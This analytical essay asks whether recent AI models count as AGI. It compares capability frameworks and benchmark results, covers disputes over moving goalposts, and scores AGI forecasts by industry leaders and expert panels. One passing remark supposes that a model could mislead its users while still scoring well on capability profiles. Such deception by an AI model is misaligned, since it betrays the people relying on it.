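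Models do worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

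With 92 pairs, someone who guessed would often score five points above or below 50%, so the rerun doesn't prove that the newer models are worse than Fable 5. It does suggest that this kind of judgement hasn't improved along with their mathematics. The correct answers in TASTE are researchers' preferences, not the results of carrying out the proposals, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right, but a score at chance is no reason to trust its choices.

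Models show a similar weakness in biology and political science. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so another team of biologists might not get full marks either.

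In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) ran a test based on the work of a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions. A supervisor would be very pleased with a doctoral student who could design studies that well. But by the end of the degree, the student would also need to find a question worth several years' work, and the models are less convincing at that.

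### Uneven ability

Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who had suggested the term "jagged AGI" for o3 in 2025, used it again for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and also called that model "almost" AGI. Models had improved enormously in the meantime, but their abilities were still uneven enough to be called jagged.

Physical skill is one example. Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks that November. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is remarkable for a model trained mainly for language and computer work, but an employer would not let a person who failed 39 times in 100 work unsupervised in a warehouse. The result counts against a claim to match people at everything, including the physical skills that Demis Hassabis wants AGI to have, but not against a claim to be an expert lawyer or mathematician.

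The result may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

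## Could any test confirm that a model is AGI?

A test can confirm that a model meets a particular definition of AGI if that definition is precise enough to measure against. Researchers have made several serious attempts to write one since 2023, but none has produced a test that most of the field accepts.

### Depth and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems on performance and generality, using the levels of driving automation as their model. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025), or how well the system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard.

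A "Competent" general system does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places the general systems of about 2024 at only "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that Competent AGI is the level closest to what most people mean by "AGI".

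The two scales clear up much of the confusion, since people who say that AGI arrived in 2023 are usually talking about breadth, while people who deny it are usually talking about depth. But Morris and colleagues treated breadth as either "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected and proposed five levels of breadth, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. "Most tasks" is also vague. Someone who counts mainly office tasks will rate a language model much higher than someone who includes cooking and childcare. A model could also be hopeless at 40% of the tasks and still be competent at most of them.

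### A profile of ten faculties

DeepMind's second attempt, by Burnell and colleagues, starts with ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A tester would give the AI system and a large sample of adults the same private, independently audited tasks, then calculate what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty.

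The result is a profile of ten separate scores, with no overall score. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample in each faculty. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

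Most adults would fail to beat the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would succeed. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

Shane Legg, one of the researchers behind the framework, also uses a lower threshold he calls "minimal AGI". A system meets it if it can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, even if it can't match the achievements of exceptional people. A score near the median in every faculty would be a natural way to measure this. His colleague Demis Hassabis wants a system capable of devising general relativity, so the two could disagree about whether the same profile belonged to an AGI.

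Nobody can draw up a full profile yet, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks in other areas are public, so models may have trained on them. The profiles in their paper describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues also leave a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks, for separate tests, so a model that misled its users could have an excellent profile.

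### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult, and it gives real models a score. The team of 33 included Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree on many other questions about AI.

They based their list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. One version of it has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes. They ended up with ten abilities, each worth ten points:

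| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the improvement came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all in this assessment. GPT-5's figures may be a little low because the team tested it in "Auto" mode, which relied on ChatGPT's router.

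The zero for memory storage means that neither model could retain new information from recent experience. A typical question asks the model to recall what it discussed with someone yesterday, or to keep using a format that the user explained earlier in the week. A healthy adult does this without effort, but it costs GPT-5 only ten points out of 100. A model with full marks in the other nine abilities and no memory storage would score

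$$9 \times 10 + 0 = 90$$

and so would a model with nine points in every ability. The first would have to relearn its job every morning, while the second would be a slightly imperfect colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the average because it lets strengths make up for failures, and proposes a measure that rewards balance. One simple measure of this kind is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. By this measure, the balanced model still scores 90%, but the model without memory scores zero.

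The geometric mean fixes that problem but can change sharply after a small improvement. GPT-5 also scores zero on it, but a one-point gain out of ten in memory would raise that score to about 49% and its ordinary total only from 57% to 58%. Neither change reflects the improvement well. The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out memory storage would raise GPT-5's ordinary total to 63%, and giving memory storage a third of the weight would lower the total to 42%.

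The scoring also ignores ability beyond the level of an educated adult. This is reasonable in a definition of human-level ability, but GPT-5 already has ten out of ten for mathematics, so Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't have earned it any extra points.

Astra doesn't seem to have an official score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on those two models' scores in November. Anyone can score a model, since the definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two people might get different results. ARC-style puzzles belong under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 had lost only three points, so Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 could put it at most three points ahead of GPT-5 there.

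Examiners would argue more about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as keeping everything in a very long context because it can't store anything permanently. They would probably say the same of Astra's notes, which Greg Brockman counts as a form of learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't settle whether a model may rely on prompting. If Astra remembers a user's preferences only when told to consult its notes, one examiner could award most of the ten points and another none.

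### Astra against older tests

On September 10, 2026, a week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the model with tests proposed over the years. The society represents researchers who used the term "AGI" long before the large companies did. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first notes that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It then concedes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

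The Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models for the first two tests, Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. For most of the other tests in this table, the nearest evidence comes from ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Pass for a person in conversation | Earlier GPT models only |
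| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None direct; GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated robot |
| Employment test | Do ordinary paid jobs | None direct; Astra met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria for an employee, but no finished task was acceptable |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
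| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten varied tasks | None completed, as far as Marcus knew at launch |

The results hardly settle the question, partly because the tests measure such different things. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. If a machine can seem more human than people do, the test is measuring charm or conversational style as well as intelligence. Almost any large language model might pass the Lovelace Test, because nobody can fully explain from a model's design how it produces a particular poem. By contrast, Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes a coffee test that requires a robot to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen, which a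 brilliant mathematician who was paralysed would fail.

The Society also warned against treating the combined abilities of different systems as those of one. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. This is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the formalisation and verification are evidence of what Astra can do.

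### "No individual human can do that"

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that existing language models already had general intelligence. They defined it informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and didn't propose a decisive test. "We recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries", they wrote, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

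They assessed models the way people assess each other. People infer a colleague's understanding from conversation and problem solving, they argued, without looking inside the colleague's head, and become more confident as the evidence builds up. They sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, and the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November arguably belongs in the third.

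Chen's main point was that people demand more of AGI than of themselves. He told Erika Johnson it was a misconception that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, since "no individual human can do that". This is a strong argument against Hassabis's standard, and it also applies to the requirement to beat the median in all ten faculties, which most people would fail.

This argument works less well against the zero for forming lasting memories in the Hendrycks table. A person who is below average at mathematics can still remember last week's meeting and get better at a new job, and a general-purpose worker needs those abilities more than calculus. Chen and colleagues address a related complaint, that models need far more examples than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true, but both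 masters can keep learning after the game. The two teams published four months apart and largely agreed about what models could do, but they disagreed about whether a mind that can't form lasting memories is a general intelligence with a disability or falls short of general intelligence.

Philosophers who discussed the comment on Daily Nous found other problems. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, then dismisses the requirement of physical skill as a bias towards humans. Will Conner thought the four had barely answered the objection that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. The four had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle might well be intelligent, but it wouldn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

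Tim Maudlin argues that no test conducted through typed conversation could confirm that a system is intelligent. He imagines a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any such test without being intelligent, so good answers aren't enough, and how a system produces them matters too. The usual reply is that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin agrees but thinks this misses the point, which is about what the word "intelligence" means.

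Maudlin is probably right about the word. But to someone deciding whether to use the system, a table that always gave the right reply would be as useful as a genius. His objection therefore applies to claims that a machine understands or thinks, and hardly at all to definitions based on work or performance, such as the one in *Levels of AGI*.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models. He argues that we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. Human behaviour, he says, has no such alternative explanation. He would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does.

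That standard looks impossible to meet, since every computer program does what its mechanism makes it do. It would also imply that humans had never been intelligent if neuroscientists explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, and nobody would accept that conclusion. Vannacci can reply that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, but then his test depends on what a system is made of, and no system could pass it by performing better.

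*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the problem lies more in the question than in the answer. It treats human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so asking whether a machine has it is a little like asking whether a town is as good as Paris. The answer depends on which features one cares about, and someone can describe every feature accurately without reaching a yes or no.

### What would count as enough evidence

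ARC Prize considers AGI a meaningful goal that no model has yet demonstrably reached. The foundation designs its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so passing one shows only that the gap doesn't lie in the abilities it tests. François Chollet, who created the benchmarks, has argued since 2019 that a high score measures skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his position.

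After Astra's result, the foundation listed what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the real world. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself. Ben Goertzel, one of the first AGI researchers, has similar doubts. He told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But an AI that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions of AGI, even if it could do nothing more.

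Toby Walsh doubts that a single test will ever settle the matter. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and how efficiently a player adapts, which is only one part of human intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test". A large battery of tests might still do it. In principle, the statistics are easy. If a tester draws *n* tasks at random and the model passes every one, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

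$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 straight successes would put the failure rate below 1%. The difficulty is in drawing the tasks at random, because nobody has a list of all the cognitive tasks that people can do. OpenAI's charter has an advantage here, since economists do keep lists of occupations and the tasks in them. GDPval draws on such a list for its computer-based tasks.

Rebecca Johnson says AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", because a score can show how well a system performs on a benchmark but not that the system belongs to a new category of intelligence. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* argues that a bad measure is worse than none, and gives the example of measuring happiness by how many times a day someone smiles.

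Psychologists have nevertheless measured human intelligence usefully for a century without agreeing on what it is, because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well at vocabulary and puzzles will probably do well at arithmetic, so a short test predicts a lot about a person's other abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extremely unusual in a person. Tests designed for people therefore lose much of their predictive value when a model takes them. Johnson's objection is stronger against a single total score than against a profile of separate scores, which doesn't require the abilities to be correlated.

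*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, proposes treating the dispute itself as the test. It argues that people would have stopped disagreeing about AGI if it had arrived, so the disagreement shows that it hasn't. But two people can agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one uses the definition in OpenAI's charter and the other uses Chollet's. For the same reason, a panel of experts, which OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to use, would first have to agree on a definition.

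### Who moves the goalposts?

Supporters of AGI claims often accuse sceptics of setting a new requirement each time a model meets the old one. The accusation has some historical basis. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field changed its criteria so that machines still fell short.

The consultancy Forrester made this charge against Gary Marcus in September 2026, after he called Huang's announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the firm complained that Marcus had helped to write the Hendrycks definition but then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. But Marcus mentions in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that he bet on those tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of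 2024. That was about ten months before the Hendrycks definition appeared. Using the harder of his two standards suits his scepticism, but he set it before he saw Astra.

The bet also has a fixed list of ten tasks and a pass mark, so Marcus can lose it. One task is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten on the day Astra came out, but by November models were at least much closer to doing the proof task.

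Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before it applied them. It judged that Astra can build its own tools and learn within a single session but is weak at collaboration. On that basis, it declared that AGI was here and "barely competent". However, its first stage of AGI requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Other researchers would call that narrow AI, and publishing the criteria early doesn't justify such a low threshold. Forrester also sells reports on how businesses should prepare for AGI.

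The sceptics' best reply is that people often discover what a test measures only after a machine passes it. Many thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, until programs that could do nothing else beat the world's best players. Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, whose designers had expected machines to need many more actions than people. Astra instead used 51.7% fewer per level on average, and the foundation admitted that its guess had been wrong and called the result a milestone.

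Whether a new requirement is fair depends largely on when the critic announced it and whether ordinary people could meet it. ARC Prize's requirements are fair by both criteria. It said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, it hasn't changed its definition, and it tries its tests on members of the public. Walsh's prediction that Astra would fail at something an eight-year-old can do is fair by the second criterion, but it has no end point, because a critic can always look for another such task after Astra passes one.

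AI companies have also changed their standards for AGI, usually in ways that make it easier for their own models to qualify. Altman wanted AGI to keep learning after its release, but a year later Brockman was willing to count a model's notes to itself as learning. Musser sees this as a reversal, because researchers used to keep redrawing a boundary that AI companies are now trying to erase. Neither the companies' changes nor their critics' are evidence about the model itself. If a company stated its definition before a launch, along with the result that would count as failure, its critics would have much less room to change theirs.

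## How accurate have forecasts of AGI and expert-level AI been?

Company leaders have mostly overestimated how fast AI would advance, while panels of experts and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated it. The leaders' errors are better known, but some of the panels' were much larger. In late 2024, the typical AI researcher expected AI to need about 30 years to solve the kind of mathematical problem it solved in 2026.

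### How to score a forecast

People can score a forecast properly only if it gives a date, an outcome that others can check and a probability. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9², or 0.81, if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

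One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, the average score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09, which is very good, but one forecast in ten will still score 0.81. Only a long record can show whether a bad score came from bad luck or overconfidence. Nobody can score a forecast that something "may" happen, because no result would contradict it.

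Overconfidence is common even among people who follow AI closely. Carlini, a security researcher, asked people questions about AI in 2027 and had them answer with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

A count of hits and misses is less useful than a Brier score because it depends on which forecasts someone chose to count. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found one hit among five settled forecasts, but it selects the "loudest" forecasts. Neither count adjusts for how hard the forecasts were.

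A forecaster should also do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue. A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts and some "superforecasters", who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants did not beat either rule on the 38 questions settled so far. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the assumption that the present trend would continue.

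### Elon Musk

Musk has given at least five dates for AGI or something stronger:

| When he said it | Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | AGI, most likely | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026, "for sure" | Less than four weeks left |
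| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Open |

*Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported Musk's April 2024 forecast at the time, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) recalls his forecast from May. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts, seems fair in calling the April forecast "mostly false" and adding that the uneven abilities of current models make it hard to judge.

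Musk introduced the April 2024 forecast with "My guess is", which might mean a probability of about 60% and a Brier score of 0.36. He made the 2025 forecast "for sure", which means close to 100%, so it will score nearly 1 if it fails. He became more confident after moving the date. His oldest forecast now looks like his best, since several well-informed people also expect AGI by about 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against it when he made it, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022).

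Marcus also offered Musk a $1 million bet on the 2025 deadline, and another critic, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't reply. His silence is weak evidence about what he believes, because $1 million means little to him and Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that the August 2026 forecast only moves the deadline from 2025 to 2027. The wording did change, since "anything digital" excludes physical work, but Marcus is right that Musk didn't mention the earlier miss.

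### Dario Amodei

In March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". He didn't say whose code, so whether he was right depends partly on whose code is counted.

If he meant all code, the forecast was clearly wrong. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it after six months. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is not strong evidence, but Fortune reported a similar figure from Satya Nadella, who said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of Microsoft's code.

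If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, he was much closer. About seven months after the forecast, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams", but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote an average of about 50% of the code that staff merged into shared projects. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting all useful code, including scripts that are run once and thrown away, would bring the average nearer to 90%.

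On the reading most favorable to Amodei, the forecast was wrong by the usual way of counting code and arguably right by a looser one. Redwood Research took his words to mean about a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than a coin toss. Redwood itself expected AI to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months. By January 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI wrote all their code, Fortune reported. But Anthropic's own figure in mid-2026 was 80%, according to Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* If that figure covers merged code, the company was still short of 90% after more than a year.

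The Brier score penalizes a forecast that comes true a month late as much as one that never comes true. Someone who had given Amodei's forecast a 5% chance would have earned a nearly perfect score of 0.0025, but someone who expected AI to write most of Anthropic's code fairly soon was better prepared than someone who dismissed the idea.

Amodei added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code, which people often quote as a firm prediction despite the "may". The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, Anthropic's engineers would work less than twice as fast, because AI makes it easy to produce code that hardly anyone needs.

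In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the main criterion, which is intellectual ability matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that AI can meet this criterion in mathematics. The evidence for biology is weaker, because the best models rarely chose the right next experiment in LabBench.

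### Sam Altman and OpenAI

In January 2025, Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, but it cannot be scored because Altman wrote "may". Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people still found agents too unreliable to use. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that autumn, tens of thousands of programmers began to say that agents could handle significant projects. Altman was roughly right about the date for programming, though few companies could have shown a material change in output by the end of the year.

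He also said in 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during the current American president's term, which ends in January 2029. That forecast has a deadline and a rough probability but no definition of AGI, so people may still disagree after the deadline about whether it came true.

OpenAI's forecast for AI in scientific research was too cautious by at least a year. In 2025, the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, but one of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

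That month, Altman said that a year earlier he hadn't expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, but now thought it might happen. Marcus mocked this because thirteen months earlier Altman had compared GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. But the two statements are compatible, since superintelligence means something well beyond a human expert.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

In October 2026, Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine and gives the years as 2028 or 2029.

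In 2025, Hassabis said that AI might be three to five years from inventing theories like relativity, his benchmark for AGI. In January 2026, he said five to ten years. His estimate therefore went from about 2028–2030 to 2031–2036 and back to 2028–2029 in less than two years. Progress in 2026 was a good reason to change the forecast, but such large swings suggest that each estimate deserved a wide margin of error.

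Legg's forecast is much easier to score. In November 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Unlike Altman, he has defined his term. The 65% forecast will score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't. It is fairly consistent with his forecast in 2025, when he gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years.

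Outside experts expect AGI much later. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its regular panel when most panel members would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

The panel's definition is harder to meet than Legg's. It requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that did as well as the typical person could meet Legg's definition decades before any system met the panel's.

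### Forecasts that were too slow

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters gave the four results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

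The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Their excessive caution was therefore specific to AI and did not extend to technology in general.

Forecasts about research mathematics were even further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million prizes, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and helped to solve another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. According to Aigazine, an expert panel had given a 20% chance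 that AI would solve such a problem, or greatly help to solve one, by 2030. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027.

The developer Aidan McLau's forecast was too early. In 2024, he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false, but he was off by only about nine months, compared with 28 years for the median researcher.

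Todd also compared recent panel forecasts with results. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 may account for some of the later rise, but the forecasts had already proved too low before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

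Todd says he underestimated progress because he wasn't sure whether the acceleration in 2024 would last. He forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. Earlier experts didn't always underestimate progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers against what had happened by about 2022, and judged their forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

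### Thinking without writing it down

*Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5.5's 50% time horizon was about 3 minutes. Using results up to April 2026, the paper predicted that the 50% time horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

They tested Astra in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" means "chain of thought", the written reasoning) puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Five months after the data ended, Astra had therefore probably passed the level forecast for 2028 and may have reached the one for 2030. The UK AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

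The estimate is shaky because Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the set had too few long tasks to show where Astra would start to fail. Fitting a curve to the short-answer tests alone gave an estimate of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which cut the estimate to 19 minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data justified that assumption. If the reader is right, the true figure is higher and the original forecast was even further off.

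The best evidence for the original forecast is that Astra's typical horizon was only 2 to 3 minutes on the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable figure, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall result. But this leaves out the tests that were easiest for Astra, so it probably understates Astra's ability.

### One year ahead

Forecasts for the following year have been much better. In a survey by the AI Digest that opened at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported the results, including these four:

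| Benchmark | Starting score, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. The forecasters were less accurate about AI revenue and public opinion. They expected the leading companies to earn about half of what they did. They also overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem by a factor of about three.

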